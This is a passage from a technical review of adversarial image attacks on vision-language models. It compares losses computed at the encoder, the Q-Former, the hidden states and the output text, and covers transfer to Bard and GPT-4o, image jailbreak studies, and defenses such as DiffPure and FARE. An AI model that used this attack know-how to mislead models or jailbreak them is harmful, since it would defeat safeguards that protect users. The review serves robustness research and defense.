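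Outside that group, QAVA images computed on InstructBLIP transferred much better to MiniGPT-4 than to LLaVA, which shares neither InstructBLIP's encoder nor its Q-Former. They cut MiniGPT-4's CIDEr captioning score from 89.7 to between 12.9 and 18.0, a drop of 80 to 86%, and LLaVA's from 116.9 to between 79.9 and 86.5, a drop of 26 to 32%. The attack still had a real effect on an encoder it wasn't computed on, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test an encoder loss under the same conditions, so the Q-Former may not be responsible for that effect.

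InstructTA has a similar gap in its evidence. For LLaVA-1.5, Otter and CogVLM, it combines a pooled loss on the victim's own encoder with a Q-Former loss computed with InstructBLIP's encoder. Compared with the pooled loss alone, the combination raised the success rate from 1.8% to 4.1% on LLaVA-1.5, from 1.7% to 3.7% on Otter, and from 7.1% to 10.3% on CogVLM. But the combination also adds a second encoder, and surrogate ensembles improve pooled attacks too, so the gain may not come from the Q-Former.

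The video experiments distinguish more clearly between victims with and without a Q-Former. Huang and colleagues compared three surrogates that have a Q-Former with two that have a linear projector. The Q-Former surrogates reached 69 to 75% on Video-LLaMA and 54 to 63% on VideoChat, while the linear ones reached about 57% and 50%. Both victims build on BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former. On Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which have no Q-Former, the two groups of surrogates were within a few points of each other. Components shared between surrogate and victim explain this pattern at least as well as the richer interaction between image and text in a Q-Former, which Huang and colleagues credit.

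In the IPGA tests, only the closed models might share neither module with the surrogate. On 500 images with questions about details, IPGA succeeded 15.0% of the time against GPT-4 and 10.6% against Gemini 2.5, compared with 10.4% and 6.2% for the best pooled baseline. Adding residual alignment raised IPGA's rate to 16.6% on GPT-4 but lowered it to 8.2% on Gemini. Another version of the paper, which used only 100 images, reports higher rates of 24% and 15% for IPGA, compared with 18% and 8% for the best baseline.

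The lead of 4 to 5 points in the larger test is probably real. But Cao and colleagues don't specify the surrogate encoder for these tests, and the baselines didn't include M-Attack or any patch-token attack. The results therefore don't show that a Q-Former loss beats the best encoder losses on closed models.

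## Losses on language-model hidden states and output text

A projector loss is computed on V, the visual tokens that enter the language model. An attacker who runs the whole surrogate can compute the loss later in the pipeline, on the language model's hidden states or its output text. A loss on the output text most directly measures what the attacker wants, but its gradient passes through the most components that a victim model may not share.

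### From the answer back to the pixels

A hidden-state loss needs a target picture, x_t, and a prompt. The surrogate processes the altered image and the target picture with the same prompt, and the attacker minimizes the distance between their hidden states at a chosen layer j:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ D(Sᵢ(j) for x + δ, Sᵢ(j) for x_t)

where i runs over n chosen token positions. At layer 0 and the image positions, this is a projector loss that pairs visual tokens by position. At the last layer and the prompt's last position, it is close to a loss on the output, because the model computes its probabilities for the next word from that one hidden state.

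An output-text loss needs no target picture. The attacker chooses target words y₁, …, y_m and minimizes

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x + δ, prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the surrogate gives three target words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41. The gradient with respect to each word's score is −(1 − p), so the three words have weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The least likely word therefore has the most influence on the next step. Once the surrogate reliably writes the sentence, the loss is close to zero, even if the image's features are very different from those of a picture of what the sentence describes.

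For either loss, a small change dx in the pixels changes L by

dL = r · A_LM · A_proj · A_enc · dx

A_enc contains the derivatives of the patch tokens with respect to the pixels, A_proj contains those of the visual tokens with respect to the patch tokens, and A_LM contains those of the hidden states or word scores with respect to the visual tokens. The row vector r contains the derivatives of the loss. An encoder loss has its own r and uses only A_enc, or part of it, while a late loss also depends on the surrogate's projector and language model.

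The prompt enters through A_LM, because its tokens determine how strongly the language model attends to each visual token and how it uses the content. A loss on the answer always depends on the question, but a loss on hidden states can partly avoid this dependence. In most language models, each token attends only to earlier ones, so the hidden states at the image positions don't depend on a question that comes after the image.

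### How far one prompt carries over to others

Suppose a visual token v holds two numbers and the score of the target word is q · v, where q depends on the prompt. One prompt gives q = (2, 0) and another gives q = (0, 2). An attacker who uses only the first prompt has no reason to change the second number, and might change v by (1, 0), which raises the score by 2 under the first prompt but doesn't change it under the second. An attacker who uses both prompts would make a change such as (1, 1), which raises the score by 2 under each.

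Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, measured this effect on OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP at 16/255. They optimized each image to make the model give one fixed, neutral answer whatever the prompt, and counted only exact matches. Their method, CroPA, uses ten prompts and also learns a change τ to the prompts' word vectors. The image lowers the loss while τ raises it:

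min over δ, max over τ: L(x + δ, prompt + τ)

The optimizer therefore keeps searching for versions of the prompt on which the current image fails. CroPA does not use τ when it tests the finished image. The table gives targeted success rates on OpenFlamingo, the same model used to compute the images.

| Task | One prompt | Ten prompts | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% |
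| Questions about the specific image | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Classification | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Captioning | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Overall | 22% | 62% | 74% |

An image optimized for one prompt failed on most others, even on the same model. Increasing the number of prompts from one to five gave most of the benefit, and going beyond ten added little. CroPA's advantage seems to come from prompts that can't be typed, because τ moved their word vectors to points between real words. When Luo and colleagues converted the altered vectors back to the nearest words, they recovered the original prompts.

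CroPA's overall rate also varied with the target text, from 55% to 87% across six short targets, with no clear relation to their length or how common they were. Adding two example pictures to the input lowered CroPA's rate from 74% to 70% and the ten-prompt version's from 62% to 54%.

CroPA's images transferred across prompts but poorly across models. Their success rate was close to zero between models with very different architectures, and about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, although those two have the same type of encoder and related Q-Formers. QAVA's images, computed with a loss on the Q-Former's outputs, kept almost all of their effect within that family. The two results aren't directly comparable, because QAVA's images only had to make the answers wrong, while CroPA's had to make the model produce an exact text. Still, they fit the idea that computing the loss after the language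 model adapts the image to that particular language model.

### The 2023 comparison on Google's Bard

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, compared an encoder loss with an output-text loss on Bard, Google's chatbot, now called Gemini. They tested 100 images in September 2023, running each attack for 500 steps at 16/255. Both attacks used the same optimizer, which varies the image's frequency content and searches for perturbations that work on all surrogates at once.

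| | Image-embedding loss | Text-description loss |
|---|---|---|
| What the loss does | Pushes the encoder's image embedding away from its clean value | Raises the probability of a target sentence |
| Surrogates | Encoders of ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2 | BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 |
| Bard misidentified the main object | 22% | 10% |
| Bard rejected the image | 5% | 1% |

An attack counted as a success if Bard got the main object wrong, even if its description didn't match the attack's target sentence. Mistakes about color, number or background didn't count. Bard never got the main object wrong on the unaltered images. The text attack used a target sentence because a picture has many correct descriptions, and lowering the probability of one can lead the model to write another.

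With 100 images, the difference between 22% and 10% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Dong and colleagues suggest that vision encoders resemble each other more than language models do, especially since the commercial language models were much larger than their open surrogates.

The embedding attack's advantage may also come from its surrogates. It used three different encoders, whereas BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all have the same EVA-CLIP encoder. In a smaller test on 20 images, the embedding attack fooled Bard on at most one image with a single encoder, on two or three with a pair, and on four with all three. With only one encoder, the embedding loss did no better than the text loss. Twenty images are too few to reverse the ranking, but the comparison between the two attacks doesn't separate the effect of the loss's stage from the effect of using different encoders.

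The embedding attack's images also fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time, Bing Chat 26% and ERNIE Bot 86%. Bing Chat rejected another 30% of the images. Dong and colleagues didn't test the text attack's images on these systems.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest because later encoder attacks did far better on commercial models. M-Attack, for example, reached 95% on GPT-4o in 2025 under its lenient criterion, even though it had to reach a chosen target. In QAVA's later gray-box tests, a loss on InstructBLIP's answers also did less damage than one on the outputs of its Q-Former, an earlier stage. But a text objective can help there too, since the generation term contributed most to IPGA's Q-Former loss. So the problem may be less the use of a text objective than sending the gradient through a large language model that the victim doesn't share.

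### Failed transfer among more than 40 models

The largest test of output-text losses concerns jailbreaks, which make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models, including 18 that they built and released. Most came from Prismatic, a suite of models that combine different encoders, language models and training data. They adjusted each image to raise the probability of a compliant response to every request in a training set, then used a judge model to score responses to new requests, with higher scores for more harmful and more useful responses.

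They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on the model it targeted in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had undergone safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Images made by attacking eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried pairs of models that should make transfer easier. Four of the Prismatic models started from the same encoder, language model and randomly initialized projector, but one was trained on a base dataset and the other three on that dataset plus more data. The researchers attacked the model trained on the base dataset alone and tested the images on the other three. They also tried pairs with different training procedures and pairs from different points in one model's training.

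| Relation between the attacked and tested models | Result on the tested model |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, additional training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Same model, trained for 3 epochs instead of 1 | Score of about 40%, against about 30% without the attack |
| Same starting weights, projector trained alone first | No transfer |
| Eight attacked models, all nearly identical to the tested one | Close to the maximum score, except on the model whose projector was trained alone first |

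The attacked model itself scored about 87.5%. Between a third and three fifths of the attack's gain carried over with additional training data, but less than a fifth did with two more epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training.

The exception in the last row suggests that transfer depends on the projector. In that version, the projector first trains while the language model stays fixed, and then both train together. Joint training therefore starts from a different projector than in the other versions, but from the same encoder and language model. Even attacking all eight close relatives produced no transfer to this model.

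A change of prompt can't explain these failures, because each image also worked on new requests when shown to the model it was computed on. Nor can differences between encoders explain them all, because many pairs of source and victim models shared an encoder. A shared encoder was usually enough for a strong effect on the victim when the attack used an encoder loss instead.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give the optimizer too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ options. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 color values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has almost 2 million digits. That freedom would explain why fooling eight models took no more steps than fooling one.

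The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, because encoder attacks use images too. A perturbation budget also leaves a vast number of possible images. At 16/255, each value still has up to 33 levels, so the number of possible versions of an image of the same size has about 1.2 million digits. Perhaps the difference is how tightly each loss constrains the image. Matching a target picture's features imposes hundreds or thousands of conditions on the encoder's output, while any image that makes the surrogate write the right words satisfies an output-text loss.

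Transfer may depend on the attacker's goal as well as the stage attacked. An attacker who wants the model to describe a dog can copy features that many encoders extract from pictures of dogs. No ordinary picture makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so a jailbreak has no such features to copy. The study is therefore strong evidence about image jailbreaks but weaker evidence about output-text losses that only change a description. The 10% result on Bard shows that such losses can transfer to an unfamiliar model at least sometimes.

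### The representation-space argument

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, by some of the same researchers, proposes a general explanation based on the difference between attacks that change the input (data-space attacks) and attacks that directly perturb a model's internal features (representation-space attacks). It argues that data-space attacks can transfer between models, but representation-space attacks can do so only when the two models' features are geometrically aligned.

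The proof compares two networks that give the same output for every input. The first computes φ(x) and then w · φ(x). The second computes Q⁻¹φ(x), which is the same information in different coordinates, and then takes its dot product with Qᵀw. A change to the input affects both outputs equally. A perturbation d added to the features changes the first output by w · d and the second by w · Qd, and these two changes can be very different.

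For example, let the first network store the numbers (a, b) and use the weights (3, −1). The second stores (b, a) and uses (−1, 3), so both output 3a − b. An input change that raises a by 1 raises both outputs by 3. But adding (1, 0) directly to the stored numbers raises the first output by 3 and lowers the second by 1.

With many features, chance alignment becomes very unlikely. If Q is a random rotation or reflection and d is the strongest perturbation of its length against the first network, the share of the effect that carries over to the second network averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√H for H features. With 4,096 features, the standard deviation is about 1.6%, and the probability that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is less than 3 in a billion.

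Experiments on classifiers and language models mostly fit this prediction. Perturbations added to the pixels transferred well among ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed, while those added to middle-layer features mostly did not. Some perturbations added at the first layer also transferred. In language models, the group optimized 80 artificial word vectors placed before the prompt. These rarely worked on independently developed models but transferred well among 13 differently fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. Corresponding features had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between those versions and below 0.05 between independent models.

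### Whether it covers encoder losses

By this definition, every attack that alters pixels is a data-space attack, wherever its loss is computed. An attack with an encoder loss uses features to choose the perturbation but applies it to the image. The result on middle-layer perturbations therefore doesn't show that attacks with middle-layer losses transfer poorly. ILA, for example, improved transfer with a middle-layer loss while changing only pixels.

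But the strict definition can't explain the failed image jailbreaks, because those also alter pixels. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* therefore treats text as the real input of a vision-language model and an image as a perturbation of the language model's features. On this view, an image attack can fail because each model's projector maps visual content to different coordinates.

But if all images count as perturbations of features, attacks with encoder losses should also fail to transfer between models with different projectors, but many of them do transfer. SGHA-Attack and PRAF-Attack reached high success rates on models with different projectors and on commercial models whose components are unknown. Neither reading of the argument explains why the stage where the loss is computed affects transfer.

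The proof also assumes that the two networks agree on every input, including adversarial ones. Real models learn from ordinary photographs and may disagree on other inputs. Suppose a patch token holds two numbers, p₁ and p₂, where p₁ measures how much the patch looks like a dog and p₂ is always near 0 in ordinary photographs. The surrogate and the victim share an encoder but differ after it. The surrogate's score for "dog" is p₁ + 5p₂, and the victim's is p₁ − 4p₂. These scores nearly match on ordinary photographs, so training does little to make the two models' weights on p₂ match.

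Changing the second number raises the surrogate's score fastest, so an output-text loss mostly changes that number. A change of (0.2, 1) raises the surrogate's score by 5.2 but lowers the victim's by 3.8. A targeted encoder loss pulls the token toward that of a real dog, (1, 0). This raises both scores by 1, so the encoder attack works on the victim even though it has a smaller effect on the surrogate.

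This would explain why a shared encoder can be enough for an encoder loss but not for an output-text loss, though it is only an inference from the published results. Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found in *FORCE* that images optimized on output text rely on fragile, model-specific features in early layers, which is consistent with this explanation. A direct test would use both losses with the same surrogates and the same target description, then measure how far each attack's patch tokens lie from those of ordinary pictures.

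The explanation applies less well to untargeted encoder losses, which don't pull features toward those of a real picture. These losses may still work because almost any large change to the features of a shared or similar encoder can spoil a description.

### Where output losses do transfer

An output-text loss can transfer well when the attacker changes words instead of pixels. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* optimized text suffixes on two Prismatic models at a time and tested them on 14 others. The success rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the victim and was somewhat higher when the models shared a language model. The suffixes may have transferred better than images because they were drawn from a limited set of tokens, or because they reached the language model without passing through a projector.

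For images, the clearest counterexample is Schaeffer and colleagues' attack on eight near-identical models. This setting is realistic if a developer releases several versions of a model and an attacker wants to fool the next one. The attack helps much less against a commercial system with no closely related public models.

Attacks can also transfer more weakly. Schaeffer and colleagues note that earlier adversarial images by Qi and colleagues made other models' outputs more toxic without fully jailbreaking them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* lists three ways successful image attacks tend to differ from failed ones: they make meaningful changes to the picture, aim for generally toxic output instead of compliance with any request, or target one particular response. It is unclear which of these matters most.

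### What is known about matching hidden states

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* comes close to testing the earliest hidden-state loss. It perturbs an image's features after the projector, optimizing the perturbation against the language model alone. These perturbations transferred when added to the corresponding features in other models. The paper takes this as support for blaming the projector, since the language models seem similar enough for perturbations to transfer between them.

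The paper's summary attributes this success to aligned features after the projector, but no two models it measured had similar features there. A better explanation may be that the language models respond to visual tokens in similar ways, even though the projectors map the same photograph to different points. An attacker who can only upload an image can't alter the visual tokens directly, so the perturbation would first have to survive the victim's encoder and projector, which the experiment bypassed.

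Later hidden states look more promising at first, because models with the same underlying language model had very similar final-layer features for the same photographs, even with different projectors. An attacker could use such a layer as a shared target by making the adversarial image's hidden states match those of a real picture.

However, models that produce similar features for ordinary photographs may not do so for adversarial ones. The output-text loss in Schaeffer and colleagues' study depends directly on the final hidden states, and it failed to transfer even between models with the same language model. Matching a real picture's hidden states might transfer better, because they provide many more target values than a short text does. But the gradient would still pass through the surrogate's projector, so the adversarial image could still depend on that projector's peculiarities.

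The choice of layer may matter less than how similar the models are. Losses on early, middle and final layers did almost equally well in the cross-modal prompt injection tests, but those tests used two closely related models. Repeating the comparison on models with different projectors, and adding an encoder loss on the same surrogate as a baseline, would show whether a hidden-state loss improves transfer.

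## Results against robust encoders and cleaned images

A defender can clean each image before it reaches the encoder, or fine-tune the encoder so that small pixel changes move its features less. Either defense could change which stage is best to attack if perturbations aimed at one stage survive it better than those aimed at another.

### SGHA-Attack on cleaned images

Wang and colleagues tested SGHA-Attack, which matches target pictures at several encoder blocks, against four cleaning methods.

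Bit reduction to 4 bits rounds every color value to one of 16 levels, which lie 17 steps apart on the 255-step scale. A perturbation of 8 steps moves only 8 of every 17 starting values to a new level, but each of those moves by 17 steps, so the average shift is still 8 steps. Bit reduction therefore makes the perturbation noisier but no smaller on average.

JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of patterns, from smooth to fine, and stores the fine ones less precisely. This removes much of a perturbation made of fine detail. ComDefend compresses the image with a neural network and then reconstructs it. DiffPure adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

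The table gives targeted success rates at 8/255. The first number in each cell is for AttackVLM, a pooled attack, and the second is for SGHA-Attack.

| Victim | No defense | Bit reduction | JPEG | ComDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 72.1% / 89.4% | 60.0% / 81.7% | 51.2% / 77.1% | 28.7% / 56.0% | 13.2% / 27.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 82.8% / 94.7% | 42.6% / 73.9% | 12.4% / 27.4% | 9.0% / 24.3% | 7.1% / 18.5% |
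| InstructBLIP | 84.0% / 95.7% | 43.5% / 74.4% | 10.6% / 25.1% | 9.7% / 23.3% | 7.6% / 18.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 81.0% / 95.6% | 39.3% / 73.4% | 8.9% / 24.2% | 7.3% / 22.4% | 6.4% / 16.2% |
| LLaVA | 61.0% / 96.4% | 30.3% / 76.4% | 11.4% / 38.1% | 4.4% / 18.0% | 2.6% / 11.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15.6% / 73.4% | 9.5% / 44.4% | 3.5% / 15.8% | 1.3% / 7.4% | 0.8% / 3.8% |

SGHA-Attack outperformed AttackVLM in every comparison, but both attacks lost most of their effect under the stronger defenses. On LLaVA, JPEG compression cut SGHA-Attack's rate from 96.4% to 38.1% and AttackVLM's from 61.0% to 11.4%. With DiffPure instead, the rates fell to 11.9% for SGHA-Attack and 2.6% for AttackVLM.

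JPEG compression weakened SGHA-Attack much less on UniDiffuser, where the attack kept 86% of its original rate. UniDiffuser's encoder uses 32-pixel patches, while the other five victims' encoders use 14-pixel patches. Larger patches may lead the optimizer to produce coarser perturbations, which JPEG preserves better, but UniDiffuser differs from the other models in many other ways.

Wang and colleagues conclude that aligning features at several depths makes the target's content more robust to cleaning. On LLaVA, SGHA-Attack kept 40% of its original success rate under JPEG, compared with 19% for AttackVLM. But an attack that succeeds on nearly every image can probably lose some of its effect and still succeed. LLaVA-NeXT is a better test because neither attack was close to 100% on it. SGHA-Attack and AttackVLM kept almost the same share of their original success rates on that model: 60% and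 61% under bit reduction, 22% each under JPEG, and 5% each under DiffPure. SGHA-Attack's lead on LLaVA-NeXT after cleaning is therefore mostly the lead it had before.

Chain-of-Attack, a pooled attack, also came close to SGHA-Attack under DiffPure, reaching 10.8% on LLaVA against SGHA-Attack's 11.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Its untargeted success rate, meaning how often it made the victims' answers wrong, was 3 to 13 points higher than SGHA-Attack's on all six models. Wang and colleagues attribute Chain-of-Attack's weaker targeted results to high-frequency noise that purification easily smooths out, but that explanation fits poorly with its higher untargeted success after purification. However, the untargeted rates are hard to interpret because DiffPure can change what a picture shows, and the tests include no purified images that hadn't been attacked.

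The attack's optimization doesn't include the cleaning step, so the success rates apply to an attacker who doesn't expect a defense. An attacker who expects JPEG compression could add an approximation of it to the surrogate and optimize through it, which would probably raise the rates.

### PRAF-Attack on cleaned images

The comparison in the PRAF-Attack paper is more demanding because its baselines include stronger attacks on the encoder's final layer. Wang and colleagues applied JPEG compression and DiffPure to adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then averaged the targeted success rates over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MiniCPM-o 4.5, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3.5.

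| Attack | Features in the loss | No defense | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Pooled output | 60.7% | 40.8% | 13.8% |
| FOA-Attack | Pooled output and last-layer patch tokens | 64.5% | 44.7% | 16.9% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Pooled output | 77.6% | 58.2% | 34.5% |
| MPCAttack | Final features of several kinds of model | 81.8% | 67.8% | 37.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | Pooled output and intermediate blocks | 88.6% | 70.1% | 42.7% |

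The attacks rank in the same order in all three columns. PRAF-Attack's lead over MPCAttack, which uses the same five surrogates, shrank from 6.8 points to 2.3 under JPEG and to 4.8 under DiffPure. On MiniCPM-o, the two tied at 68.1% under JPEG. FOA-Attack led M-Attack by 3 to 4 points with or without a defense.

The largest difference is between M-Attack and M-Attack-V2, which target the same stage. After DiffPure cleaned the images, M-Attack-V2, which adds crops and a surrogate, succeeded two and a half times as often as M-Attack. Purification acts as one more random change to the image, so a perturbation that works across many crops and encoders may be more likely to survive it.

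Wang and colleagues attribute PRAF-Attack's resilience to its use of intermediate layers and its gradual increase in target resolution, which they say together embed coarse structure instead of fine noise. The gradual increase alone could explain the resilience, since the early targets contain no fine detail to copy. The ablations of SGHA-Attack and PRAF-Attack both use uncleaned images, so neither measures how much the intermediate layers contribute under a defense.

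DiffPure also seems much weaker here than in the SGHA-Attack tests. PRAF-Attack kept 52.6% on LLaVA-1.6, while SGHA-Attack kept 11.9% on LLaVA. The most likely reason is that PRAF-Attack's budget is twice as large, though the victims, surrogates and success criteria also differ.

### FARE and the stage of its loss

Cleaning leaves the encoder as it is. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, instead fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 to resist perturbations. Their method, FARE, minimizes

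L_FARE(x) = max ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖², over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where g₀ is the pooled output of the original encoder and g that of the encoder in training. For each training image, ten PGD steps look for the perturbation that moves g furthest from g₀(x). A weight update then pulls g back. FARE thus runs an untargeted pooled attack inside the training loop and trains the encoder against it. It needs no labels or captions, and two passes through ImageNet cost about 0.2% of the compute that CLIP's original training took.

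FARE works at the pooled stage because its loss uses the vector that CLIP compares with captions. TeCoA, an earlier method, also works at this stage. It trains the encoder to classify perturbed ImageNet pictures by their similarity to class names. TeCoA's loss depends only on how the direction of g compares with those class names, so the encoder's features can change in other ways, whereas FARE trains g to stay close to its original value.

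Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this preserves CLIP's similarity scores. For any caption vector u,

|cos(g, u) − cos(g₀, u)| ≤ 2‖g − g₀‖ / ‖g₀‖

If g₀ has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, no caption's similarity changes by more than 0.1. The paper also argues that, as the loss approaches zero, the new encoder can replace the old one in a vision-language model without affecting its performance. That would follow if the model used g, but LLaVA uses patch tokens, which can change while g stays the same.

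In practice, the patch tokens remain usable. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining the projector or the language model. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions. The attacks have a budget of 4/255 and use an output-text loss that makes correct captions less likely.

| LLaVA's encoder | Budget in fine-tuning | No attack | Images computed on this LLaVA | Images computed on OpenFlamingo with CLIP |
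|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 25.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 93.5 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 115.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 108.8 |

Fine-tuning with FARE at 4/255 lowered the score on unaltered images by 11%, about half as much as TeCoA did. With this defense, LLaVA kept 40% of its clean score when the attacker could differentiate through the whole defended model. Adversarial images computed on a model with the original CLIP had no visible effect on the defended model. Some scores under attack are higher than the clean scores because the attacks covered only 500 images, while the clean scores cover the full dataset.

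In the CLIP row, images computed on OpenFlamingo with an output-text loss lowered LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two models share only an encoder. Image jailbreaks with the same kind of loss had failed to transfer between models with a shared encoder. An attack that only has to spoil a caption evidently transfers more easily than one that has to make the model comply with a request.

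FARE also stopped attacks that tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence. With 10,000 steps at 4/255, these attacks succeeded on all 150 image-sentence pairs when LLaVA used CLIP, and on none when it used FARE fine-tuned at the same perturbation budget. The jailbreak results are less clear. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests using CLIP and 13 using FARE. Attacks at 16/255 raised these counts to 24 and 15, and attacks at 64/255 raised the FARE count to 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call the jailbreak test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

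### VEAttack on robust encoders

An output-text attack can use any weakness in the encoder, but it isn't designed to find weak patch tokens. VEAttack tests them more directly because it pushes every last-layer patch token away from its clean value. Mei and colleagues ran it on CLIP and two robust encoders, TeCoA and FARE, at 8/255, which is twice the budget the robust encoders were trained against. The table gives LLaVA's CIDEr scores.

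| Encoder used for the attack | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

When the attack used the victim's own encoder, LLaVA kept 3% of its score with CLIP and 47% with FARE. Training on the pooled output therefore also gave the patch tokens substantial protection. A plausible reason is that CLIP computes g from the same patch tokens that LLaVA's projector uses, so the training would tend to limit disturbances in them.

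But 47% overstates the protection. Images computed on TeCoA lowered the FARE version's score to 25.1, much further than images computed on FARE did. So perturbations this damaging exist within the budget, but VEAttack didn't find them using FARE's gradients. OpenFlamingo with FARE showed the same pattern, scoring 22.6 on TeCoA images and 36.4 on FARE images. Judged by the worst result in each column, the FARE and TeCoA versions of LLaVA are about equally robust, at 25.1 and 25.3, although FARE looks almost twice as good when each encoder is tested only on images computed on it.

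So protecting the pooled output also partly protects the patch tokens. These tests don't show whether the patch tokens remain easier to disturb than g, because Mei and colleagues report no class-token attack on the robust encoders. FARE's classification results, which depend only on g, can't answer this either, because accuracy and caption scores are on different scales. At 4/255, average accuracy on 13 datasets fell from 61.1% to 32.4%, so the pooled output is also only partly protected.

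Robust encoders also help attackers. At a budget of 16/255, VEAttack images computed on FARE lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score to 8.9, compared with 55.2 for images computed on CLIP. On Qwen-VL, the scores were 101.4 and 131.2. In the retrieval test on ALBEF, replacing CLIP with FARE raised VEAttack's success rate from 16.6% to 35.4%, above the two attacks designed for transfer that had previously beaten it. Mei and colleagues found that attacks on FARE change CLIP's patch tokens more than attacks on CLIP change FARE's. They suggest that a robust encoder responds little to small, fine noise, so the optimizer has to make changes that affect other encoders too. The loss and the stage where it was applied stayed the same throughout, so these differences came only from the surrogate's training.

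### Where to place a defensive loss

Wang and colleagues conclude from SGHA-Attack that defenses should protect an encoder's internal feature hierarchy, but for a victim like LLaVA, it is enough to protect the patch tokens that the projector reads. A disturbance at block 14 affects LLaVA's answer only if it changes those tokens. If they stay close to their clean values for every perturbation within the budget, the attack fails, whichever stage the attacker's loss targets.

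This suggests moving FARE's loss from g to those patch tokens:

L(x) = max Σⱼ ‖pⱼ(x + δ) − pⱼ⁰(x)‖², over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where pⱼ is the token for patch j in the layer the projector reads, and pⱼ⁰ is its value in the original encoder. Changes in different tokens could no longer cancel. The loss would also keep the clean tokens near the values the projector learned to read, which might reduce the cost to captions of unaltered images. On the other hand, it would constrain hundreds of vectors instead of one, and the encoder might be unable to satisfy all those constraints without losing detail.

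A defender could compute the loss one stage later, on the projector's output, because unlike a transfer attacker, the defender has the projector of the model being defended. The resulting encoder would suit that model best and might protect others less well. Qwen3-VL would need loss terms at several depths, because its language model receives intermediate features directly. Its developers also trained the encoder along with the rest of the model, but Schlarmann and colleagues note that FARE can be applied after such training with little extra computation.

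These proposals follow from what each model takes as input. Testing them would require fine-tuning the same encoder with each loss and attacking every version at several stages. Mei and colleagues cite other work, by Hossain and Imteaj (2024) and Malik and colleagues (2025), that refined adversarial fine-tuning and scaled up the vision encoder. They also propose checks that detect adversarial visual tokens before the language model receives them.

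## How far the published results can be compared

The title of the M-Attack paper claims a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Two later papers measured the same attack on GPT-4o at 68.1% and 47%. Those gaps are as large as most gains researchers credit to a new loss function, so a comparison between stages has to start with how each team measured success.

### M-Attack on GPT-4o

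| | Li and colleagues, small test | Li and colleagues, large test | PRAF-Attack paper | SGHA-Attack paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 86.8% or 61.4% | 68.1% | 47% |
| Pairs | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Target | Picture | Picture | COCO photograph | COCO sentence |
| Criterion | Similarity above 0.3 | Similarity above 0.3 or 0.5 | Similarity above 0.5 | GPT-4 judges that the answer reaches the target |

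Much of the spread in results comes from the criterion for success. In the large test by Li and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered M-Attack's success rate by 25 points on the same images. The surrogates don't explain the spread, because all four tests used three CLIP encoders as surrogates, with a budget of 16/255.

The 100-image set was probably easier than average. If the true rate at 0.3 is 86.8%, a random set of that size would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 95%. Li and colleagues also chose the step size for Claude 3.5 after comparing several on Claude itself, which tends to inflate the reported rate.

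At a threshold of 0.5, the large tests roughly agree. Jia and colleagues measured 60.3% in the FOA-Attack paper, close to the 61.4% in the M-Attack paper. The 68.1% in the PRAF-Attack paper is higher by more than chance would explain. Different target pictures could explain the difference, as could an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts.

The 47% is harder to explain. In the SGHA-Attack tests, Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate target pictures from a sentence. M-Attack matches a picture, so if the generator leaves out a detail of the sentence, the attack never receives that detail but may still lose credit for missing it. Wang and colleagues also give no numerical threshold for the judge. In the PRAF-Attack tests, M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o was 47.8% at a threshold of 0.6, so a slightly stricter judge could explain the difference by itself.

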